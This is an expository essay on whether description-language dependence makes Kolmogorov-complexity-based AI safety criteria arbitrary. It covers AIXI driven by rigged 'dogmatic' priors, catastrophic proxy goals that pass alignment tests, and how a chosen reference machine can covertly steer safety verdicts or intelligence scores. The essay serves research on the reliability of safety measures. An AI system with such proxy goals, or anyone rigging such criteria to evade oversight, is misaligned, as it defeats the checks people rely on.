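# Does dependence on description language make simplicity-based safety criteria arbitrary?

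## Description length and what the invariance theorem guarantees

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of ten thousand ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and it has become the usual way to define "simple" precisely, as having a short description.

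AI safety researchers have proposed several uses for description length. Some would penalise an AI for its effects on the world, weighting the penalty by description length. Others would restrict an AI to concepts with short definitions, infer what people want from the simplest explanation of what they do, or estimate how likely training is to produce a dangerous goal by counting the bits needed to specify that goal. Each proposal uses a count of bits in its safety criterion, meaning a rule that sorts actions, plans, concepts or systems into acceptable and unacceptable.

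Description length depends on the language the programs are written in. One language may have a built-in command for something that takes a page of code in another. If a criterion approves a plan under one language and rejects it under another, and nobody has a reason to prefer either language, the approval looks arbitrary. How serious this worry is depends on the invariance theorem, which dates from the 1960s, and on the size of a constant in it.

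### Programs, machines and bits

Measuring description length requires choosing a machine, or equivalently a language, called the reference machine. A machine U takes a string of bits, the program, and either prints a string x and stops or never finishes. The description length of x on U, written K_U(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes U print x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduce the idea with ordinary programming languages such as LISP and Java, running on a computer with unlimited memory, and readers lose nothing by thinking of it that way.

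The reference machine has to be universal, meaning it can simulate every other machine. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace the exact definition to Solomonoff. A machine U is universal if for every machine V there is a fixed string t such that U, given t followed by any program p, does what V does with p. The string t, which Solomonoff called "translation instructions", is an interpreter for V.

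No choice of machine makes everything simple, and a language that favours some objects has to do so at the expense of others. There are 2^n strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, so on any machine, fewer than one in 2^k of these strings has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

Programs also have to be self-delimiting, which means the machine must be able to tell from the bits alone where a program ends, so no program may be the beginning of another. *Binary Lambda Calculus*, computer scientist John Tromp's overview of a tiny programming language he designed for measuring complexity, points out that everyday computing also uses extra storage to mark where data ends. A file system stores the length of each file separately, and the C language adds a character to mark the end of a string.

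The condition that no program begins another lets us turn lengths into probabilities. If U reads the results of repeated coin tosses as a program, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n). Under this condition, these events are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. So if every object x gets the weight 2^(−K(x)), the weights also sum to at most 1. These weights form the simplicity prior. Each extra bit of description halves an object's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand, and a hundred divide it by about 10^30. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains and defends Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives every computable hypothesis about the source of some data a weight of this kind and then updates the weights by Bayes's rule as data arrive.

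It often helps to describe an object with a two-part code, which first names a set or model that the object belongs to and then picks the object out of that set. For example, a string of 1,000 bits might contain exactly 100 ones in no particular order. A short program can name the set of all such strings. The set has about 2^464 members, so about 464 more bits identify the string, and the total is still less than half the string's length. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the first part as the structure in the object and the second as its randomness. For a given set, only the first part depends much on the language, because an index into a set of N members takes about log2 N bits in any language. The theory of structure functions covers how to choose among the many possible splits.

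A practical obstacle is that no program can compute K. The online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives a short proof. Suppose some program P could compute K. Then another program, W, could go through all strings in order of length, use P to compute K for each, and print the first string whose K exceeds the length of W. But W would itself be a description of that string, and it would be shorter than the string's shortest description, which is a contradiction. So P cannot exist.

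People can find upper bounds on K by writing a short program or running a compressor such as gzip, in which case choosing a compressor means choosing a language. Tromp has a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones; gzip needs 344 bits for the same output and bzip2 needs 352. Because a compressor is not universal, the theorem below bounds its disagreement with K in only one direction. Any safety criterion used in practice will rely on a stand-in of this sort.

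### The theorem and its proof

Let U and V be two universal machines. There is a number c_UV, the same for every x, such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c_UV.

To prove it, let p be the shortest program that makes V print x, so p has K_V(x) bits. Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter t for V. Given t followed by p, U does what V does with p and prints x. The shortest program for x on U is therefore no longer than the length of t plus K_V(x). Because t is the same for every x, its length is a constant, c_UV, and K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c_UV. Exchanging the two machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c_VU, where c_VU is the length of an interpreter for U that runs on V.

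The numbers c_UV and c_VU are the translation constants between the two machines. If U is LISP and V is Java, c_UV is the length of a Java interpreter written in LISP, which is added only once, however much the Java program prints. The bound applies to program length, not running time. When Tromp (2026), in *Nesting interpreters*, ran a small task through up to five layers of lambda calculus interpreter, each layer multiplied the number of steps by roughly 11 to 15.

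For very long objects the constant hardly matters. The number of bits needed to describe the first n digits of π grows like log n on every universal machine, while n coin tosses take about n bits. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory is "inherently asymptotic". It supports claims about how description length grows, but they call a bare statement that one particular object has complexity b "not very meaningful". This is awkward for AI safety, where a criterion has to be applied to one particular plan or goal.

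A stricter definition of universality does not narrow the choice of complexity function. Kolmogorov required only that a reference machine satisfy the inequality above against every other machine, while Solomonoff required the prefixed interpreter. Bauwens and colleagues proved that both definitions allow exactly the same set of complexity functions. In the version of the theory without self-delimiting programs, that set includes functions that give only even description lengths and others that give only odd ones.

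### Order, reversal and rigging

Most uses of simplicity compare one object with another, so what matters is whether the order survives a change of machine. Suppose x is simpler than y on V, with a gap of g = K_V(y) − K_V(x) bits. Moving to U can lengthen x by as much as c_UV and shorten y by as much as c_VU. Hence

K_U(y) − K_U(x) ≥ g − (c_UV + c_VU).

If the gap exceeds the sum of the two constants, the theorem guarantees that x stays simpler. With a smaller gap, the order may reverse. Under the simplicity prior, a change of machine can multiply the odds between two hypotheses by up to 2^(c_UV + c_VU).

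Reversals happen between perfectly respectable languages. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, works with two of the smallest languages known. Programs in the lambda calculus consist of function definitions, function applications and variables. Combinatory logic has no variables at all, only two fixed functions and the operation of applying one thing to another. Tromp gives each language a plain binary code, and then looks at fixpoint operators, the device that lets a function call itself. Three versions, by Haskell Curry, Alan Turing and Tromp, have these lengths in bits:

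| Fixpoint operator | Lambda calculus | Combinatory logic |
|---|---|---|
| Curry's | 25 | 65 |
| Turing's | 30 | 59 |
| Tromp's | 38 | 35 |

(Tromp reports five of the figures; the 38 follows from his coding rules.) The ranking in one language is the reverse of the ranking in the other. A rule that admitted only the simplest of the three would select Curry's operator in the lambda calculus and Tromp's in combinatory logic, though nobody designed either language with this comparison in mind. The figures are lengths of particular expressions and their translations, so they are not strictly values of K. Still, Curry's version is the shortest possible in the lambda calculus, and Tromp's exhaustive computer search found nothing shorter than 35 bits in combinatory logic.

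Someone who is free to design the machine can do far more. Given any universal machine U and any object y, they can build a rigged machine R that prints y when it reads the single bit 0 and, when it reads a 1, runs the rest of the input as a program for U. R is universal because putting a 1 in front of any U program makes it an R program. If x takes 40 bits on U and y takes 60, then x takes 41 bits on R and y takes one. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes essentially the same construction. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which proposes a complexity measure for short sequences, calls it the most trivial example of the general problem that any sequence has the lowest possible complexity on some machine.

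By the invariance theorem, a rigged machine can shorten an object's description by no more than the length of the interpreter needed to simulate that machine. Rearranging the inequality gives c_UR ≥ K_U(y) − K_R(y), which here is 59 bits. Making a million-bit object look trivial would take an interpreter about a million bits long, and anyone who compared the machine with ordinary ones would notice. A 60-bit object needs only 59 bits of bias, which could pass for an ordinary difference between languages. Whether rigging can be detected therefore depends on how large the ordinary differences are.

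### How long real interpreters are

Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of his 1965 paper, doubted that anyone could single out one reference machine "without explicit arbitrariness". But he supposed that reasonable choices would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", and that the complexity of *War and Peace* was therefore well defined for practical purposes. That seems right for a novel. *War and Peace* has about three million characters, and experiments he cites found around one bit of information per character in literary prose, so a discrepancy of 500 bits would be less than 0.02% of the total. For small objects he drew the opposite conclusion, writing that it is meaningless to ask how much information the string 0110 conveys about the string 1100.

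He offered no measurements. Tromp's interpreters supply some:

| What the interpreter runs | Language of the interpreter | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Lambda calculus | 130 |
| Lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | Byte-based lambda calculus | 829 |
| Brainfuck | Brainfuck | 1,269 |
| Turing machines, in Roger Penrose's encoding | The same encoding | 5,495 |

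The bottom two rows are self-interpreters. Their lengths show how compactly a language can define itself, which is some guide to its simplicity, but they are not translation constants, because no translation is needed from a language to itself. Tromp's universal machine for the lambda calculus is a self-interpreter. It was 236 bits long in the 2006 paper, 232 in the later overview and 196 by January 2026.

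The top two rows give the interpreter lengths in both directions between one pair of languages, as the order-preservation bound requires. They add up to 747 bits, though Tromp states the 617 without proof. The theorem therefore guarantees that these two languages rank two objects in the same order only when the objects' description lengths differ by more than 747 bits. If both descriptions are shorter than 747 bits, their lengths can't differ by that much, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their order. Some substantial objects have descriptions this short. For example, Tromp has a 167-bit lambda calculus program that generates the infinite sequence of prime numbers. Under the simplicity prior, a difference of 747 bits changes an object's weight by a factor of about 10^225.

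These are upper bounds on the true constants, since someone may write a shorter interpreter. Programs in this field do get shorter with effort. Tromp, for example, reduced the explicit constant in one standard inequality about the complexity of pairs from 2,288 bits to 657. But the languages in the table are also far smaller than those that engineers use. Bauwens and colleagues recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into a few kilobytes, and from that rough analogy they estimate that the constants between practical programming languages are 10^4 to 10^5 bits, the range Kolmogorov had hoped to avoid.

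Whether a constant of hundreds of bits is too large depends on how complexity is used. Leonid Levin, quoted by Bauwens and colleagues, observed that complexity often appears in the exponent of an important expression, where a tolerable constant is in the tens of bits. He proposed a reference machine and thought some version of it might keep the constant that small, but as far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody later used it. Others have since tried to find a natural machine. The constant is a frequent problem for researchers who measure short strings. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) says the problem is worst for strings shorter than the universal machine itself, typically hundreds to thousands of bits, and *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) warns that two machines may rank such strings differently.

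### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call a simplicity measure arbitrary may have any of three complaints in mind, and they call for different answers.

Description length always changes with the description language, which is one complaint against it, but this alone is harmless. A machine that requires an extra 1 at the start of every program adds one bit to every description length without changing any comparison between them, much as switching from Celsius to Kelvin raises every temperature reading without changing which objects are warmer.

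A more serious objection is that changing the language can change the criterion's final decision about a case. A comparison of two description lengths can reverse only if they differ by less than c_UV + c_VU bits. For a fixed limit, the range in which the decision can change is a little narrower. Suppose a criterion accepts any plan whose description is at most T bits long, and T stays the same when the language changes. A plan that takes at most T − c_UV bits on V also passes on U, and one that takes more than T + c_VU bits on V also fails on U. Only plans between those two lengths can get different verdicts.

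Bauwens and colleagues discuss a criterion of this type from statistics. To test whether a coin is fair, someone tosses it n times. If the resulting string has a description d bits shorter than n, that is evidence against fairness with an effective p-value of 2^(−d), so a saving of 30 bits gives an effective p-value of about one in a billion. But changing the description language can easily create or destroy a 30-bit saving. They see no practical hope of basing a formal standard of statistical proof, such as one for use in court, on any specific complexity function. They suggest that a large language model might supply the probabilities instead, though people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

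The remaining complaint is that someone can steer the verdict by choosing the language. For this to happen, the verdict must depend on the language, and the person choosing must have a stake in the outcome and know at least roughly what the objects will be. A language that a disinterested party fixed years earlier may still give a bad verdict, but it wasn't chosen to produce that verdict. Steering is easy to hide if 50 bits of translation are enough to flip the verdict. If flipping it takes 50,000 bits, the language must be so lopsided that an auditor could find the bias by inspecting the interpreter.

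The same questions therefore apply to every proposal below: how many bits of translation between description languages would change its result, who chooses the language, and whether more data removes the dependence on that choice.

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that one can make Solomonoff's predictor expect any continuation of a short sequence by choosing a suitable machine, but they add that the effect fades as the sequence grows. If a computable rule generates the sequence, the probability that the predictor gives to wrong next symbols, summed over all time, is at most K ln 2, where K is the description length of the whole infinite sequence. Changing the machine can raise K by at most the translation constant, so each bit of that constant adds at most 0.69 to the bound on total error. Even the 617-bit constant from Tromp's table adds at most about 428, spread over an endless sequence.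 For short sequences, Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the predictor never really starts from a short string.

The same arithmetic applies to two rival hypotheses. If a change of language moves the prior odds by 747 bits, and each observation favours the true hypothesis by one bit on average, then roughly 750 observations make up the difference. But if two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, no amount of data will change their odds, so the choice of language permanently determines which one is favoured. A criterion used to approve or reject a plan before anyone sees the results has a similar problem, because the observations that could correct the prior would come after the decision.

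## A universal agent misled by its choice of reference machine

In 2000 Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's theory of prediction with planning. The agent weights every computable environment it might be in by a simplicity prior, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because its prior is uncomputable, but theorists use it to study how very capable goal-directed systems would behave.

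*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, for almost any policy, some reference machine makes AIXI follow it, and that experience need not correct the agent. AIXI therefore depends on the choice of reference machine, much as Bayesian statistics depends on the choice of prior. Hutter's earlier retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), had contrasted the two, describing AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined" and Bayesian statistics as leaving the choice of prior open.

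### Prediction tolerates a bad machine

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The record of all this is the history, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. AIXI's beliefs about its environment form a universal mixture

ξ = Σ w_ν ν,

where ν runs over all environments that a program can describe and the weight w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)). Environments that predict the history badly lose weight by Bayes's rule. AIXI then picks the action with the highest value, meaning the expected discounted sum of future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

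The choice of reference machine does limited damage if the task is only to predict a sequence. Each bit that a machine adds to every description raises the bound on Solomonoff's total error by about 0.69, so 20 extra bits raise it by at most 14. The predictor recovers because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict the rewards of its own behaviour accurately, but not the rewards of actions it never tries. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

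### The indifference prior

Their first construction concerns an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. They take an ordinary universal machine U and build a machine U' that reads the first m bits of any program as a mask. U' flips the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1, then gives U the altered actions and the rest of the program.

Under the simplicity prior, program bits behave like coin tosses, so the mask is random and so are the actions that reach U, whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own random mask bit.

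This machine would be easy to detect because all its programs are longer than m bits. For an agent with a lifetime of a million steps, the machine could have no program shorter than a million bits. The construction also fails if someone extends the agent's lifetime without changing the machine.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction is much cheaper. Choose any computable policy π, however poor. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, ν starts to give reward 0 and continues to do so forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Now choose a small number ε and give the agent the beliefs

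ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture because every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its original weight. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. The share of belief in ν is 1/(1 + ε), and the share in ξ is ε/(1 + ε).

Suppose the agent has followed π so far, and that continuing is worth more than ε according to ξ. Since ν and ξ agree about what happens under π, continuing is also worth more than ε according to ξ'. If the agent departs from π, the ν part of its beliefs predicts only zeros. Even if the ξ part predicts the maximum reward of 1 forever, the value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent follows π.

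The agent also never revises its belief in ν, because ν and ξ assign the same probability to every history in which the agent follows π. After a billion steps, its belief in ν is still 1/(1 + ε). Observations could separate the two hypotheses only if the agent departed from π, and the prior makes it expect to lose too much reward by doing so.

Leike and Hutter apply this to a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A policy that gets every third bit right receives an average reward of 1/3. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy will also get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Solomonoff's predictor, whose observations don't depend on its actions, would recover from the same bias. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at this game if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then doesn't affect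 its choices.

The construction works even if the whole mixture ξ is not among the agent's hypotheses. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike gives each environment a modified copy that matches it as long as the agent follows π and punishes any departure from π. He then moves nearly all of the original's weight to the copy. Other Bayesian agents can be manipulated in the same way if their hypotheses include such copies and someone else sets the weights.

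### What the rigging costs in bits

Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the interpreter lengths between an ordinary machine U and each of their rigged machines:

| Prior | To run the rigged machine on U | To run U on the rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π, threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log2 ε, rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of U's interpreter for itself, and O(1) is a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on m, π or ε.

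The bottom right entry matters most. When ε is one in a million, −log2 ε is 19.9, so about 20 bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one (strictly, the factor of ½ in the mixture adds another bit). No object's description is therefore more than about 20 bits longer on the dogmatic machine than on U. Those 20 bits could add at most 14 to a predictor's total error, but they can keep an agent following one policy for as long as that policy yields more than a millionth of the maximum reward.

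Often far fewer bits are enough. If the chosen policy is worth a tenth of the maximum, ε can be 1/16, which takes four or five bits. Each further bit halves the reward at which the agent would abandon the policy.

In the other direction, most of the length is K(U), which any ordinary universal machine would also require. Tromp's self-interpreter for the lambda calculus, now 196 bits, gives some idea of its size. The rest depends mainly on the policy, and "do nothing" takes only a few bits to describe. The code that punishes departures from it is also short. The two directions together probably come to a few hundred bits, no more than the 747 bits between the lambda calculus and combinatory logic. By this measure, a machine that makes AIXI do nothing could be as close to an ordinary language as two ordinary languages are to each other.

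### An intelligence score that depends on the machine

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in environment ν. The score lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same weights as the test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents this as a formal definition of machine intelligence and names as its main difficulty that nobody can compute it. More computing power would help with approximation, but it would not settle which machine supplies the weights.

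Leike and Hutter show that the weights can reverse the ranking. An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original test. Changing the test's weights can also make an unmodified AIXI score badly. Let a be AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment in which starting with a brings reward 0 forever and starting with anything else brings reward 1 forever. If the test puts weight 0.999 on ν and divides the rest among all environments in proportion to their original weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The new test keeps a thousandth of every environment's original weight, so the bias is about ten bits.

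A similar choice of reference machine can give any computable policy a Legg-Hutter score near the maximum. For the policy "do nothing", the machine can put weight 0.999 on an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent does something. A regulator who used the score to decide which systems were capable enough to need oversight would first have to fix the reference machine, and whoever chose it could steer the result by changing description lengths by about ten bits.

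Pareto optimality is another standard for judging policies, and it needs no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy does, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI. Every policy meets it because, for any rival that acts differently, some computable environment rewards the policy forever and punishes the rival from the point where they diverge.

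### Why an ordinary machine is not a full cure

Dogmatic priors are an extreme case of a problem that affects AIXI on every machine. Laurent Orseau proved that for every prior there is a computable environment in which, from some point on, AIXI's value stays ½ below the best attainable. He called this the "good enough effect". Exploring reduces immediate reward, and once the agent is fairly sure that its present strategy is adequate, the expected gain from exploring no longer makes up for that loss. The agent therefore doesn't discover a better option if the environment later opens one up.

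The choice of machine thus determines which opportunities AIXI will miss, and a dogmatic machine makes it miss nearly all of them from the first step. Leike and Hutter attribute this to discounting. Because early rewards count for more, the agent has to start exploiting what it knows before it has learned much, when its beliefs still come mostly from the prior.

### Adding exploration

The natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own value estimates justify. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best attainable value goes to zero whichever reference machine is used.

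Another method, Thompson sampling, draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that its expected shortfall also goes to zero. But the method can be slow to overcome a dogmatic prior. If ε is one in a million, each draw has at most about one chance in a million of producing an environment in which departing from π isn't punished. So the agent follows π for about a million draws, on average, before it tries anything else. Each extra bit of bias doubles the wait, whereas in prediction it added 0.69 to the error bound. The bias eventually wears off, but at 747 bits the wait is too long for that to matter in practice.

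Random actions work faster against this prior, since a single departure followed by a non-zero reward refutes ν. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, study an agent that predicts the returns from its actions directly, without modelling the environment, and acts at random a small fixed fraction of the time. They prove that its value eventually comes within any chosen tolerance of the best attainable, provided its prior gives some weight, however small, to the truth. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, their theorem allows random exploration on at most one step in ten thousand. They extend the result to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it, once it too explores at random. The theorem gives no bound on how long either agent takes to come within the chosen tolerance.

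These guarantees also don't account for the harm that exploration can do, because they all compare the agent with the best that anyone could do from its present situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap, with low rewards and no way out, meets the standard perfectly because it can no longer do better. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

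Better exploration can't avoid this problem in general. For example, an agent might be in either of two environments, where it must start by choosing action A or B. In one environment, A leads to reward 1 forever and B to reward 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by choosing, and it can't undo the choice, so it has to rely on its prior. Exploration can therefore replace a good prior when mistakes are reversible, but safety criteria matter most when mistakes are irreversible.

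### Environments without traps

If the agent's hypotheses include no traps, the dependence on the machine disappears in the limit. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get back to any state. Leike and Hutter note that when all the hypotheses are ergodic processes and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayesian agent's value converges to the best attainable without extra exploration. No environment in this class can punish the agent permanently, so a dogmatic prior can't be built from the class.

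This is a good reason to choose hypotheses with care, and the assumption may be true for a game or a resettable simulator. But it is false for an agent in the world, where people die and some damage can't be undone. An agent built on this assumption would be confident that every mistake is recoverable.

Something like hell also appears in AIXI's beliefs when nobody has rigged the reference machine. Some programs stop producing output, which leaves part of the probability unassigned, and how much depends on the machine. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier work that treats the missing part as a chance of death, equivalent to a state with reward 0 forever. The designer's choice of reward range then determines how the agent treats death. It is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if they are all negative, in which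 case the agent seeks it out.

### False beliefs about the agent itself

A badly chosen reference machine can mislead an agent even if the agent's model of the environment is almost exactly right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Some plan a fixed number of steps, k, and rely on a prediction of their own behaviour after that. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1.

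The environment in their proof has two actions, up and down. Going up gives a fixed reward R at every step until the agent first goes down, and gives nothing after that. Going down gives nothing for the first k steps, then a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the agent keeps going down. They choose R so that going down forever is the better plan.

They then build a reference machine that gives its shortest codes to several copies of one program, which describes both this environment and a policy of always going up. Under the resulting prior, the agent knows almost exactly how the environment works. But it expects that after k planned steps down it would go back up and get nothing, so it never starts going down. Since it always goes up, its prediction about itself keeps coming true. With k = 20 and a discount factor of 0.9, R can be about 0.11, and the agent keeps choosing that forever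 although 1 is available.

The result disproves a 2023 conjecture that Self-AIXI would learn to act optimally except in exotic cases. The result requires a specially built reference machine. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework replaces an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding. Some of their other theorems hold on every machine. For example, under a simplicity prior over whole universes, the agent's behaviour is always evidence about its environment, because a universe containing similar agents has a shorter description.

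### Are these machines unnatural?

The obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural and hope the examples will help others say what a natural one is. Hell also has no special advantage in an ordinary language, because an environment that rewards every departure from π forever has almost the same description as one that punishes it, with a 1 in place of a 0. The two should therefore get roughly equal weight, but their descriptions may still differ in length by a few bits either way, which can matter here.

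Making the objection precise is harder. One could require any proposed machine to have short interpreters to and from a trusted machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the question to which machine to trust. Going by the figures above, a limit on interpreter length loose enough to admit both the lambda calculus and combinatory logic would probably also admit a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing.

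One example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* would pass any limit on how much description lengths may change. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that runs only programs with a formal proof that they don't overstate their expected reward. Leike modifies the reference machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the modified machine gives the same outputs as the original and all description lengths stay the same. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so no program can have the required proof, and AIXItl has no program it can run.

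An auditor could still catch a dogmatic machine that favours a long policy, because the machine has to contain the policy, but might miss one that favours a short policy. Short policies include doing nothing, repeating one action and going round a loop, but also planning algorithms with briefly stated goals, which can behave in complex ways.

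## Estimating the chance that training produces a dangerous goal

Developers don't write an AI's goals directly. Training adjusts the system until it scores well, and systems with different goals may score equally well. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits, description lengths could in principle show how likely a dangerous one is. But those lengths depend on the reference machine. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, switching to a machine that shortens the dangerous goal's description by enough bits relative to the others can turn a remote risk into a near certainty.

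### Dangerous goals that pass a test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which people give every possible state of the world a score f between 0 and 1. Training gives the agent its own scores, g. The developers can't make g identical to f, but they can guarantee that g meets some condition, such as disagreeing with f on at most a fraction β of all states. Any g that meets the condition is called a proxy. The agent steers the world towards the states with the highest g. A proxy is catastrophic if, as the agent's power to steer grows without limit, the expected value of f falls to the lowest f of any state, regardless of the starting point or the agent's optimisation method.

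An agent can cause a catastrophe even if it disagrees with people about only one state. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and therefore four states. People give 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight and 0 to the state in which they collide. An agent that agrees about the other three states but gives the collision 1.0 passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the states, and it will cause the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, and don't rate all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as the test allows one state of disagreement. In their continuous version of the model, catastrophic proxies exist however strict the test is, because a proxy g can have a spike at the worst point that is narrow enough to pass.

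These theorems concern only whether such functions exist. In a companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross grants that the spiked function isn't particularly natural and that the theorems give no estimate of how often training would produce it. A simplicity prior is the obvious way to get one, but Cross notes that the choice of universal machine can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

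### How one bit changes the estimate

Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let P_U(g) be the chance that U prints g when coin tosses supply its program. Suppose training draws a function from this prior and keeps it only if it is a proxy. The chance of catastrophe is then

P_U(C) / P_U(F),

where F is the set of all proxies and C the set of catastrophic ones.

To push this towards 1, choose any catastrophic proxy c and a number n. Build a machine U_n that reads its program one bit at a time. If it meets a 0 among the first n bits, it prints c and stops. If the first n bits are all 1, it runs the rest of the program on U. U_n is universal for the same reason as the simpler rigged machine R. Since n coin tosses all come up 1 with probability 2^(−n), the new prior is a mixture:

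P_n(g) = (1 − 2^(−n)) · [1 if g = c, otherwise 0] + 2^(−n) · P_U(g).

Write a for P_U(F), the share of the original prior that falls on proxies, and q for the original chance of catastrophe. On U_n the chance of avoiding catastrophe is a(1 − q)/(2^n − 1 + a), which goes to 0 as n grows. If the machine favours a harmless proxy instead of c, the chance of catastrophe is aq/(2^n − 1 + a), which also goes to 0. The table gives the chance of catastrophe when q is one in a thousand:

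| n | Machine favours c, a = 1 | Machine favours c, a = 0.001 | Machine favours a harmless proxy, a = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.5005 | 0.9990 | 1 in 1 million |
| 5 | 0.9688 | 0.99997 | 1 in 31 million |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 0.999999 | 1 in 1 billion |

The value of a matters so much because the test discards every function except the proxies, and the rigged machine puts its extra weight on one of those proxies. In reality a would be far below a thousandth, since hardly any random program prints something close to human values. If a is 2^(−100) and n = 1, training has about a one in 10^30 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

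An auditor would find this bias if c is a nearly complete account of what people value, because an interpreter for U_n has to contain c.

A subtler machine doesn't need to contain c. Let T be the operation that takes a value function and raises the score of its lowest-scoring state to 1. If the new machine reads a 0 among its first n bits, it runs the remaining program on U and applies T to the result. The human value function f now takes n more bits than on U, but T(f), which ranks the worst state highest, takes only one more. Suppose that people rate no state as perfect, the test allows one state of disagreement, and f had most of the weight among proxies. Then nearly all of that weight moves to the catastrophic function T(f). The interpreter needs only the code for T, which is a few lines long in most languages and contains nothing about human values.

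Estimates can disagree even if nobody chose a description language to get a particular result. Translating between the lambda calculus and combinatory logic takes 747 bits of interpreter, which is enough to allow the estimated chance of a dangerous goal to be one in a million in one language and nearly 100% in the other, though the actual difference may be much smaller.

### Looking for a natural machine

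If only some Turing machines were natural, the estimate could use one of those. In 2009, Hutter listed identifying natural Turing machines among the field's open problems. Accepting only machines with short interpreters to and from a trusted machine still requires choosing which machine to trust.

We can't identify the natural machines by looking for the largest group that can translate into one another with short compilers, because of a symmetry Müller describes in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*. Suppose we apply a computable relabelling of strings to everything a group of machines prints. If one machine could emulate another with a certain 200-bit prefix, its relabelled version can emulate the relabelled version of the other with the same prefix, so all the compiler lengths within the group stay the same. Now suppose the relabelling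 swaps the catastrophic proxy c with a harmless one and leaves every other string alone. If the original machines made the harmless proxy simple and c complex, the relabelled machines do the reverse, and comparing compilers within each group can't show which group is the natural one.

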